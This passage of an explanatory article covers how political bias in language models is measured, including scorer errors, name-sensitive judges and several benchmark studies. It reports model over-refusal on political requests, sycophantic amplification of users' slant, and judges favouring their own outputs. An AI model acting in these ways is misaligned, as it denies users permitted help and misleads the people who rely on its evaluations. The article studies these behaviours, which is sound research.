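| Reported opinion | "The mayor called Hale's law horrible." | Treats the mayor's opinion as the model's |
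| Irony | "Great, another committee." | Positive |
| Hedging | "Some studies suggest that the law may have been a success." | Counts "success" at full strength |
| Disclaimer | "It is important to treat every candidate with respect and fairness." | Positive, although it praises nobody |
| Translation | "Her speech was not terrible", from the French "pas terrible", which means "not very good" | Turns mild criticism into faint praise |
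| Unfamiliar text | "Hale is unpredictable", scored by a classifier trained on film reviews | Positive, because critics like unpredictable plots |

Reported opinion is the hardest of these to settle, because the selection of quotes can itself favor one side. If a model quotes three critics of Hale and none of Reyes, a tester may want the score to reflect that. Counting quoted opinion toward the score and excluding it are both defensible, but the raters and the scorer have to follow the same rule.

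VADER also makes errors on long balanced answers, because its score drifts towards −1 or +1 as text gets longer. Disclaimers distort a comparison when the model adds them more often for one politician than for another. They tend to use the same phrases, so the tester can usually find and remove them before scoring.

Translation errors matter when a tester compares languages. In *Generative AI*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ibrahim (2025) asked six models ten questions, seven of them on sensitive subjects, in English and Arabic. Amazon's sentiment service rated the English answers as more positive or mixed and the Arabic answers as more neutral. Bilingual speakers judged how consistent the answers were, and their judgements agreed with the automatic scores on the harmless questions but not on the politically charged ones. Ten questions are too few to estimate the error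 in general, but the scores failed on the kind of subject that tests of political bias use.

### How a scorer can create a gap without reacting to names

Even a scorer that ignores names can create a false gap if it makes more errors on one subject than on another. Suppose every answer about Hale and Reyes is neutral, and the scorer wrongly labels 15% of the answers on crime and 5% of those on parks as negative. Crime is the subject of 80% of the answers about Hale and 20% of those about Reyes, and the rest are about parks. The shares that the scorer labels negative are

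Hale: 0.80 × 15% + 0.20 × 5% = 13%

Reyes: 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 5% = 7%.

The model seems to criticize Hale almost twice as often, although none of its answers criticize anyone. With 1,000 independent answers per senator, the gap of 6 percentage points is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, so it would be statistically significant. The scorer's overall accuracy of 90% would not reveal the error either.

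Comparing the senators within each subject removes the false gap, since both get 15% on crime and 5% on parks. Matched prompts on the same subjects help for the same reason. But a question like "What should voters know about Senator Hale?" lets the model choose the subject, so the tester has to sort the answers by subject before comparing them.

### Scorers that react to names

Other scorers do give different scores depending on who the sentence mentions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition to rate emotions and sentiment in tweets. They wrote 8,640 simple sentences, including many pairs such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". Other pairs compared first names common among African Americans with those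 common among European Americans.

More than 75% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender or race. Of the 36 that rated how positive a sentence was, 29 gave higher scores to the European American names and four to the African American ones. The average differences were below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those for race were closer to 0.01. However, one system's scores for a single pair differed by 0.34. On a scale from −1 to +1, a difference of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is close to the difference of 0.08 between Hale's and Reyes's mean scores.

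Most of the systems without a statistically significant bias did poorly in the competition. That doesn't mean that accuracy causes bias, because the scores of the systems with no significant gender bias usually varied more from pair to pair, which makes a consistent difference harder to detect.

Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on four scorers, including those used with BOLD and a newer benchmark called SAGED. They took sentences from a collection of stereotypes and attributed each one to different groups, as in "Males usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic." Only the group changed, so an unbiased scorer should have given every version the same score. The largest differences in the average scores were:

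| Scorer | Highest score | Lowest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, sentiment | Bankers, doctors, nurses and teachers, 0.049 | Construction workers, 0.046 | 0.003 |
| DistilBERT, negative sentiment | Black people, 0.565 | Asian people, 0.522 | 0.043 |
| Regard classifier, negative regard | Atheists, 0.673 | Christians, 0.510 | 0.163 |
| Detoxify, toxicity | Black people, 0.267 | White people, 0.096 | 0.171 |

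VADER did well because its dictionary has no ratings for most group names, but it can still score the rest of the sentence wrongly. BOLD's published results on religion didn't use the regard classifier, so the classifier's large gap between atheists and Christians doesn't discredit them, but it would distort a new test that used the classifier.

Demchak and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributes to a score. In a sentence about a retired butcher, "Teachers" made the regard score much more negative, while "Bankers" hardly affected it. Averaged over all the sentences, however, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.340 and 0.334. An explanation of one striking example can therefore mislead readers about how the scorer usually behaves.

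Politicians' names can have similar effects. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested a Polish sentiment model that their own laboratory had built. When they entered the names of 24 politicians with no other text, the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100. After adjusting for gender, politicians from the main opposition party scored 5.8 points higher than those from the ruling party, or 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1. In politically charged sentences the difference shrank to 2.3 points, presumably because the other words also affected the score.

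Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the people who labelled the training texts had passed on their own political views. When they retrained the model without the texts that mentioned these politicians, the bias fell from 5.8 points to about 1.6. Some bias remained, perhaps because they couldn't remove every related text. For example, the data still included tweets about one politician's dead twin brother. The researchers suggest using word lists as a politically neutral alternative. This would stop names from affecting the score, but the tester would need to watch for errors caused by the subject matter.

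### Model judges of political text

Language models are more accurate judges than word lists in many tasks, but they also contain more information about politicians. In the name-swapping test by Elbouanani and colleagues, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. Larger models were both more accurate and more biased. A tester who picks the most accurate judge could therefore choose one that reacts more strongly to names.

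Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They showed each model 200 statements with each of four party labels and with no label. On average, the Freedom Party label made a model 17.2 percentage points more likely to call a statement negative about immigration, and the Green label made it 13.9 points more likely to call it positive. The human coders had reacted only to these two parties, but the models also reacted to the more moderate ones. Telling the models to ignore the labels didn't solve the problem.

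The models' reaction can be reasonable. A promise of an "objective immigration policy" may mean different things coming from a far-right party and from the Greens, and a well-informed reader would take that into account. In a test of tone, however, the judge should rate only what the answer contains, without drawing on prior information about the politician.

The judges' errors can also differ by party. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 when statements had the Social Democrats' label and 0.37 when they had the Freedom Party's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A single average would have hidden this difference, and repeating the test wouldn't have revealed it. The Llama models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs, but even the better model's agreement with the coders was only 0.56.

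Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that researchers often don't validate the model judges they use to rate ideology. They reduced this problem by having their own judge rate only how strongly an answer agreed with a given statement. A statistical model then estimated the ideology. They acknowledge that their human check of the models they had trained to be liberal or conservative had a weakness, because they rated the answers themselves and knew what to expect from each model.

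Abboud and colleagues more thoroughly checked Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in their test with swapped country names. Two people rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's scores. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.75, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.50. Half of the pairs were deliberately difficult. On the other half, which were chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, which are reasonably close but based on only about 25 pairs.

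They also had the judge rescore some pairs with the countries' names hidden. Scores for countries in conflict or tension fell by 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. The judge's reaction to names could therefore explain a large part of the smallest gap they found between models' treatment of contested and control pairs (0.50 points), but little of the largest (2.11).

#### Judges that rate their own model

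A judge might also favour answers from the model it is based on. This is a concern for Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, in which Anthropic's model, Claude, grades both its own answers and those of rival models. The concern is greater for the small test in which GPT-4 rated only its own answers.

Such favouritism is hard to prove because a judge may prefer its own text because the text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this difficulty by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognize. Without labels showing which model had made each selection, the judges didn't favour their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised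 its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

A tester can therefore reduce the risk by deleting the names of the model and its maker from the answers. The result doesn't rule out favouritism in ordinary prose, where a judge may recognize its own style or simply like it.

Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two companies' judges differed most on Meta's Llama 4, not on Claude, which is mild evidence against favouritism towards Claude. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The judges applied different standards of equal treatment, so a tester has to define it in the rubric.

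### Hiding the names

Giving every politician the same fictional name before scoring is the simplest remedy, but other details in the answer can still identify the person. For example, "Senator Marsh, who lost the 2024 presidential election to Donald Trump" still describes Kamala Harris.

The fictional name can also affect the score. Elbouanani and colleagues used fictional names that matched each politician's gender, age and country, and the models still rated female names slightly higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower. Using one name for everyone avoids this, but causes some confusion when an answer mentions the politician's husband or home country.

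A tester can also measure how the scorer reacts to names by changing Hale to Reyes in every answer about Hale and scoring both versions. Any consistent difference comes from the scorer, and the test needs no human ratings. The tester has to leave out answers that the change makes absurd or false, such as one about Hale's campaign against Reyes. The test can't detect errors that depend on the topic, since both versions share the same topic.

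### Using several scorers

Two scorers with different weaknesses are more informative than two similar ones. VADER's scores hardly change when a different name is used, but it scores neutral text about grim subjects as negative. A model judge can take the subject into account, but its scores may be influenced by what the model learned about the politician in training. If a gap appears with both scorers, it is less likely to come from a scoring error.

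Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence. According to the documentation of Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the samples and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%. The models may have applied the rubric more consistently than people do, or they may share the same blind spots. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* came from different companies and had different political leanings, but they all scored the balanced answer left of zero, and their scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

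When scorers disagree, their scores alone can't show which one is right, so the tester has to check them against the human ratings. In *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Asgari, Wu and colleagues compared seven measures of bias on eight models and found that even measures of the same type often behaved independently.

### Correcting the figures with human labels

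Human ratings of a sample can also correct the figures for all the answers. Let q be the share of answers that the scorer labels negative, s the share of truly negative answers that it labels correctly, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels negative. Then q = ps + (1 − p)f, where p is the true share of negative answers, so

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the crime and parks example, q and f are both 0.13 for Hale and both 0.07 for Reyes, so the corrected share is zero for each and the false gap disappears.

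This correction works only if the tester estimates the error rates separately for each senator or subject. Suppose s is 0.80 and the tester uses the overall error rate of f = 0.10 for both senators. Hale's corrected share is then 0.03/0.70 = 4.3% and Reyes's is −4.3%. A negative share is impossible, and the correction has widened the false gap from 6 points to 8.6.

The correction also adds uncertainty. If the tester estimates f from 100 hand-labelled neutral answers per senator, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even if the scorer has labelled thousands of answers. A hand-labelled sample of that size would be enough to expose a very biased scorer, but not to confirm a real gap of 5 points.

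For graded scores, the tester can add the average human correction to the scorer's mean:

corrected mean = scorer's mean for all answers + average of (human rating − scorer's rating) in the sample.

If the scorer's mean for Hale is 0.04 and people rate a random sample of her answers 0.06 higher on average than the scorer does, the corrected mean is 0.10. If the sample comes from score bands, that average difference has to use the same weights as the error rates.

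The benefit of adding the scorer's ratings depends on how closely they follow the human ratings. Suppose the tester has 2,000 answers about Hale, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, and people have rated 200 of them. The human ratings alone give an average with a standard error of about 0.025. Adding the scorer's ratings reduces this to about 0.011 if the differences between human and scorer have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only to about 0.023 if that standard deviation is 0.3. In the second case, the automatic scores add almost no precision, and the tester could publish the human averages alone.

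Both corrections rely on the human ratings being correct, so any bias that the raters share remains in the result. The error rates apply only to the set of answers that the sample came from. If the company updates its model and the new version writes longer answers or adds more disclaimers, the tester needs a new sample.

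## When a difference in tone is evidence of political bias

Assume now that the scorer makes no mistakes. The model's answers about Senator Hale average 0.08 lower than those about Senator Reyes, and chance is an unlikely explanation. To get from this gap to a claim of bias, a tester needs an argument like this one:

1. The model describes Hale in less positive words than Reyes.
2. Less positive words mean that the model presents Hale less favourably.
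3. A fair model would present the two equally favourably.
4. The gap holds on the issues people ask about, and not only on average.
5. Therefore, the model is biased against Hale.

Accurate scores establish only the first line, and each of the next three can be false even if the gap is real. To call the bias political, the tester also has to find a similar gap between many politicians of Hale's party and many of Reyes's, because two individuals can differ for reasons unrelated to party.

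### Sentiment is not stance

People often support something in negative words. A supporter of Hale's asylum law, for example, may write furiously about the camps it replaced. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) found that in two collections of tweets, 56% and 54% of those supporting their target were negative in sentiment. Of the tweets on LGBTQ issues, 30% were negative in sentiment but only 7% expressed opposition.

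Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone can predict stance. They used human sentiment labels for 1,249 tweets, so scoring errors could not explain the results, and converted each label into a stance. For each of five targets, they treated positive sentiment as "in favour" and negative as "against", or the reverse, whichever worked better. This gave an F1 score of 57.2 out of 100, averaged over the two stances, compared with 65.2 for always guessing each target's most common stance and 69.0 for a simple classifier trained on stance labels. But when each target counted equally, sentiment scored higher than guessing, 53.1 to 40.1.

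Part of the problem was that about 27% of the tweets against a target, and 5% of those in favour, gave an opinion of someone other than the target. When the researchers added labels showing whether the opinion was about the target, the F1 score rose from 62.2 to 72.5 for Hillary Clinton but stayed at about 41 for the legalization of abortion. A scorer that takes the target into account may therefore help more with politicians than with policies. It can still fail with politicians, since *Stance Detection on Social Media* includes a tweet from a Clinton supporter that expresses clearly negative sentiment towards her.

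Chatbots probably attack one politician to support another less often than people on Twitter do. But they can take a side in calm language by choosing which facts to include. Here is an invented answer to the question of whether Hale's asylum law has worked:

> The law moved 4,000 cases to new courts. Hearings now take place after 14 months on average, up from nine. The program costs $80 million a year, and two counties have asked the state to review it.

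Nearly every word in the answer is neutral, and every sentence could be true. But it contains three points that an opponent would make (the delays, the cost and the requests for a review) and none that a supporter would make, such as that the law closed the old camps and opened new shelters. Counting the arguments on each side would reveal this imbalance even if the sentiment score were near zero.

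If two senators reject the same compromise and a model calls one "principled" and the other "stubborn", the wording is unfair whatever stance the model takes. A sentiment gap is direct evidence of unequal wording, but it only indirectly suggests that the model has taken a side.

### What gap would a fair model show?

Dhamala and colleagues, who included political ideologies in BOLD, call a model biased if it disproportionately produces negative text about a group or an idea. By that definition, every model they tested was biased against fascism, because fascism had the largest share of negative texts. But they did not count this as bias, explaining that they had included fascism to compare texts about extreme and moderate ideologies. They called it undesirable that fascism did not always have the smallest share of positive texts, and they advised users of such models to treat text about extremist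 ideologies appropriately.

Most people would agree with them, but the scores alone can't justify that judgement, which depends on what we know about fascism. The same comparison included communism, capitalism, populism and nationalism, and people disagree much more about how much criticism each of those deserves.

Some of the positive texts about fascism may not have been praise, either. One of BOLD's prompts is "Fascism accepts forms of modernism that". VADER would rate a continuation such as "promise strength, unity and national glory" as positive, even though it would describe what fascists offered without recommending it.

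Any claim of bias relies on an expected gap, even if the tester never states one:

unexplained gap = observed gap − expected gap.

If the expected gap is zero, the whole −0.08 gap between Hale and Reyes is unexplained. But suppose Hale has a bribery conviction, and her encyclopedia article scores 0.10 lower than Reyes's. The unexplained gap is then −0.08 − (−0.10) = +0.02, so the model's text is slightly more favorable to Hale, relative to Reyes, than the encyclopedia's. BOLD's Wikipedia sentences can serve as a reference in the same way. Any reference text may have its own slant, though, and its scores have a margin of error.

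The expected gap in tone can come from a rule of equal treatment, the facts of each record, or the judgement of the public or experts.

Zero is the right expected gap in tone between two politicians only when their records match, for example when the tester invents one record and attaches it to both names. Expecting zero for every pair has advantages, since the tester doesn't have to judge anyone's record and a company can't excuse a gap by saying that one side deserves it. But some records really are worse, and a model that writes equally warmly about an honest senator and a corrupt one misleads voters. A defender of equal treatment could reply that the model should apply the same rules to everyone, such as mentioning every senator's convictions in the same kind of language. This is a good principle, but the same rules will produce different scores for different records, so the tester can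 no longer expect a gap of zero.

If accuracy is the standard, the expected gap in tone between answers about different senators depends on what each senator has done. This standard suits users who want to know whether a politician is honest or effective. But no formula can convert a bribery conviction into a sentiment score, so anyone who likes the result can claim that the senators' records explain the gap. The tester can limit this problem by writing down the relevant facts about each senator before collecting answers, then checking whether the model includes them and states them correctly.

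Facts settle only part of most political disputes. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, told the Washington Post that most political questions have no known true answer, and that people have to add their values to the facts. His comments appear in an article by the reporter Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

The third standard is outside judgement. Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* argues that the public should shape a model's default politics, because neither governments nor a few chief executives should impose theirs. Majorities can be wrong, however, and they differ between countries. The essay answers this objection by separating values from evidence. A model should set out the main views on questions of values, but when the evidence is overwhelming, it should say so. Google's Gemini did not do this in February 2024, when it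 declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society.

Experts could judge the factual questions, such as whether a tariff raises prices. They have political views too, so the tester should not ask them whether the tariff is worth the cost.

Matching public opinion is also different from seeming fair to the public. Schaul notes that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades. A model that matched the majority would argue for it, while one that tried to seem fair would present both sides. According to Hall, people in his surveys preferred neutral answers even to answers that agreed with their own party.

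The tester should choose a standard before seeing the scores and name it in the report. Evidence of bias is strongest when several standards give the same result. For example, a gap in tone might remain when the records match, and readers from both parties might notice it.

### Averages can hide opposite gaps

Opposite gaps on different issues can cancel out in an average, as they can when a tester pools different prompts. If the answers score 0.20 lower for Hale than for Reyes on immigration and 0.20 higher on health care, a voter who asks only about immigration will still see a less favourable picture of Hale. The tester can report the gap on each issue, along with the average size of the gaps:

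average size = (1/K) Σ |g<sub>k</sub>|,

where g<sub>k</sub> is the gap on issue k and K is the number of issues. Here it is 0.20. Like the Wasserstein distance, it needs a comparison with shuffled data.

Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, found such opposite leanings in early open models. They had each of 11 models write 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics. For ten of the topics, the model also wrote headlines that were openly for and against a position, such as same-sex marriage. Software converted every headline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then found the closest "for" headline and the closest "against" headline to each ordinary one:

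strength of stance = |average similarity to closest "for" − average similarity to closest "against"|.

Meta's LLaMA-2 13B supported reproductive rights (strength 7.4) and same-sex marriage (strength 23) but opposed immigration (strength 14). If left-leaning positions count as positive, its average over the three topics is (7.4 + 23 − 14)/3 = +5.5. Without same-sex marriage, the average is (7.4 − 14)/2 = −3.3, so the choice of topics determines whether the model appears to lean left or right.

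Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic counted as neutral. That number may be low partly because Bang and colleagues counted any statistically significant difference as a stance, and with 1,000 headlines, even a small difference can be significant.

They also measured the content of the headlines separately from their style. For content, they recorded the themes, such as economics or morality, and the people and institutions named. For style, they measured the sentiment towards each of those names. Three models that supported same-sex marriage were positive about same-sex couples and negative about bans on it. These positive and negative sentiments could have cancelled out in an overall score, even though both express the same stance.

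The method can detect one-sided emphasis in calm language, but it can mistake facts for opinions. LLaMA-2 13B often wrote headlines such as "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", which is true of the United States but resembles headlines in favour of same-sex marriage. Such headlines made up 32% of the model's output on the topic, compared with 15% for the smaller 7B version, whose stance strength was only 3.3. Part of the difference in stance strength between the two models may therefore come from how often they reported a court ruling.

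Each model wrote its own "for" and "against" headlines, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may not be equally extreme. For themes and names, they compared the models with one another because they had no reliable standard for what a headline should contain. The comparison can show that one model mentions the Supreme Court twice as often as the average, but not how often a fair model would mention it. The models in the study are old, but the code is public, so testers can run it on newer ones.

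### OpenAI's test with charged questions

OpenAI wrote five questions on each of its 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question refers to border policy as "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

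OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults the company had defined, including dismissing the user's view and refusing without good reason. It also gave each answer an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). By OpenAI's standard, a model may mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. If a model answered an angry user and a calm one with different sentiment, that alone would not count as bias, but amplifying the user's political slant would.

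The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All of them were close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones. The most common faults were presenting opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and amplifying the user's slant. A sentiment score could miss all three if the wording was mild.

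Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones. This may mean that the models go along with angry liberals more readily than with angry conservatives, but the questions are not exact mirror images. For example, the liberal question about the border is why the country funds a policy while children die, and the conservative one is why it doesn't use the military. The asymmetry could also come from differences in how provocative the questions are.

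OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, homework help and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were political, the estimate would be compatible with bias in up to 10% of political responses.

OpenAI's test depends on its definition of objectivity being right and on GPT-5 applying that definition fairly, including to its own answers. *AI’s Political Architecture* criticizes both OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models as graders, and reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The published scores are for models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the test started with US English and left out web search.

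### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model helps both sides equally well. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the two requests in each pair come from opposing political perspectives. The requests cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

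- **Even-handedness** compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers.
- **Opposing perspectives** records whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- **Refusals** records whether the model declines to help.

In Anthropic's example of an uneven pair, one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets only bullet points. Both answers could be equally positive about the position they defend, so a sentiment scorer might give them the same score.

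Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did slightly better, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 almost never refused. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, compared with 46% for Opus 4.1, so its low even-handedness score did not come from ignoring the other side altogether.

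The percentages don't show which side received the better answers. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with one. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

The test also makes a more basic assumption, that a model should answer both requests equally well. This is reasonable for essays on whether taxes should be higher. But if the two requests are for the evidence for and against human-caused climate change, an accurate model will find much stronger evidence for one side, and a judge looking for equal strength could penalize it. Defenders of the test can reply that a user who asks for the best case for a view should get it, even if the view is probably wrong. That reply is sound for persuasive essays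 but not for requests to evaluate evidence, so testers should report the two kinds of task separately.

Anthropic lists other limits. The test mainly covers US politics, includes only one answer per conversation, and gives every pair equal weight, whether or not the public cares about the topic. The company also acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias. It has published the test so that others can run it. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Anthropic used the same three measures in its report on the later Claude Opus 4.5.

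### Asking readers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the political slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are the more convincing evidence, since Democrats are presumably less likely to notice a slant towards their own side. The perceived slant was four times as large for OpenAI's models as for Google's.

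Measuring sentiment can miss political bias. One answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba included the claim that "removing the death penalty promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The wording is warm, but the answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime. Respondents saw it as left-leaning.

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and rated the answers as higher in quality. These answers more often contained words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". A model might therefore improve its ratings by sounding balanced without adding any arguments. But a neutral answer from one of Google's models also gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty.

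Reader ratings are a reliable measure of bias only if people can distinguish slant from facts they dislike. Harrison reports Hall's concern that even a purely factual answer may seem biased. Readers may also fail to notice that an argument is missing if they don't already know it.

Large surveys are too expensive to repeat often, but the team did a later run with models released by late summer 2025. *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Grok then seemed the most left-leaning and that only Gemini came close to neutral.

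#### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked newer models the same questions but did not ask the public to rate the answers. Schaul explains that a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, whereas the original study had asked for longer answers. To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's 98% of the time.

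The table compares the results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with Anthropic's scores for earlier models from the same companies.

| Company | Pairs rated even-handed, Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning positions, Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
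| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab, a right-wing social network | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The four companies included in both tests rank in the same order. But Anthropic considers the differences among the top three too small to matter, and Claude and Grok differ by only one answer in the Post's 30-question test. The main finding the tests share is that OpenAI's model was the least balanced of the four.

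A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still give mostly left-leaning answers on the Post's. Anthropic's test measures whether a model does equally good work for either side when a user asks for it, while the Post's measures which positions a model presents when the user hasn't chosen a side. Someone who wants help with a speech may care more about Anthropic's test, and an undecided voter may care more about the Post's.

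The Post's result also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that its models are nearly objective on neutral questions. The type of question may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's neutral question about the border invites a summary of several concerns. The researchers asked whether the country should abolish or keep the death penalty, which invites a verdict, and their 30-word limit leaves little room for the other side. Gemini still presented both sides in 93% of its answers, so the limit doesn't force a model to choose one.

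OpenAI and Google told the Post they couldn't reproduce its findings, and Anthropic said the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models adapt their answers to the kind of user they infer they are talking to. If so, the results may also not hold for someone who has already expressed conservative views.

The Post's categories treat a one-sided answer as slanted even when one side has much better evidence. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Such conflicts would justify some of the left-leaning answers, but not one-sided answers on taxes or the electoral college, where the dispute is largely about values.

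One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Gemini's answer is the fairest if fairness means covering both sides equally. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, says neutrality is only one of the values that matter and that she worries more about answers that could harm vulnerable people. A tester who sees conquest the way Dhamala and colleagues see fascism would prefer the one-sided answers.

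## What studies of political figures and issues have found

Researchers have looked for political bias in a model's tone, the side it takes, its refusals, the slant judges see in its answers, and the labels it gives to sentences other people wrote. A result on one of these measures can't be converted into a result on another.

### Tone towards politicians, judges and journalists

Rozado measured tone most directly. He asked 20 chat models to comment on 290 people, including US presidents, senators, governors and Supreme Court justices, political journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. For each person he drew 15 prompts at random from a list of neutral ones, such as "Tell me the most important facts to know about [person]", so each model wrote 4,350 texts. GPT-4o mini labeled the sentiment of the texts, and Rozado averaged the labels separately for people on the left and on the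 right.

The chat models tended to write more positively about people left of centre. Rozado gives the averages only in a chart, which marks the statistically significant gaps. His tests overstated the certainty of these gaps if they treated the 15 texts about each person as independent. If texts about the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error would be 2.8 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

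The scorer, GPT-4o mini, may have created part of the gap. It is one of the seven models that favoured politicians of the left and centre in the name-swapping test by Elbouanani and colleagues, and Rozado does not describe hiding the names from it. He validated one of his methods against outside ratings of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80, but that method counts partisan phrases and does not measure sentiment.

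Two of his other results suggest that the judge does not fully explain the gap. He tested LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, experimental models with extra training on politically slanted text. The sentiment labels favoured the side each model was built to favour, so the judge could detect praise for the right when it was there. He also tested six base models, which can continue a text but have no training as assistants. The same judge's labels showed a much milder gap in their texts, although base models often write incoherently, which would blur any measurement.

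The most likely alternative explanation is that the people's records differ. The study did not match people on the left with comparable people on the right, and a request for the most important facts invites the model to mention convictions, resignations and lost elections. The results therefore show at most that, when asked neutral questions, chat models of 2024 wrote text that a model judge rated as more positive about people on the left. They do not show whether the text was unfair to people on the right.

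The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the study, so some readers will discount the result. They can check it, because Rozado released the prompts, answers and labels.

He also used three other methods to score the models. He compared their wording with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress (such as "gun violence" and "tax increases"), had GPT-4o mini label the leaning of their policy recommendations, and gave them three political quizzes. The chat models leaned left on all three methods as well. The base models leaned slightly left on three of the four methods but scored near the centre on the quizzes, so the choice of method changed a finding even within one study.

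### Stance on policy proposals

A Swedish study from autumn 2026 is much larger, but it measured stance. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 political issues with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and worded each request in neutral, positive and negative forms. The researchers sent all 24,717 Swedish prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the GPT model behind ChatGPT. Of the 148,302 requests, 146,350 produced usable text.

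Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five categories, from "only pro" to "only con", with a sixth for refusals. These labels record whether a text supports the proposal, whatever its tone, but the press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), calls them "neutral, positive or negative", which a reader could easily mistake for sentiment.

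Bruinsma and colleagues converted the five categories to a scale from +2 (only pro) to −2 (only con) and averaged the scores over the writing tasks. On neutrally worded prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any issue.

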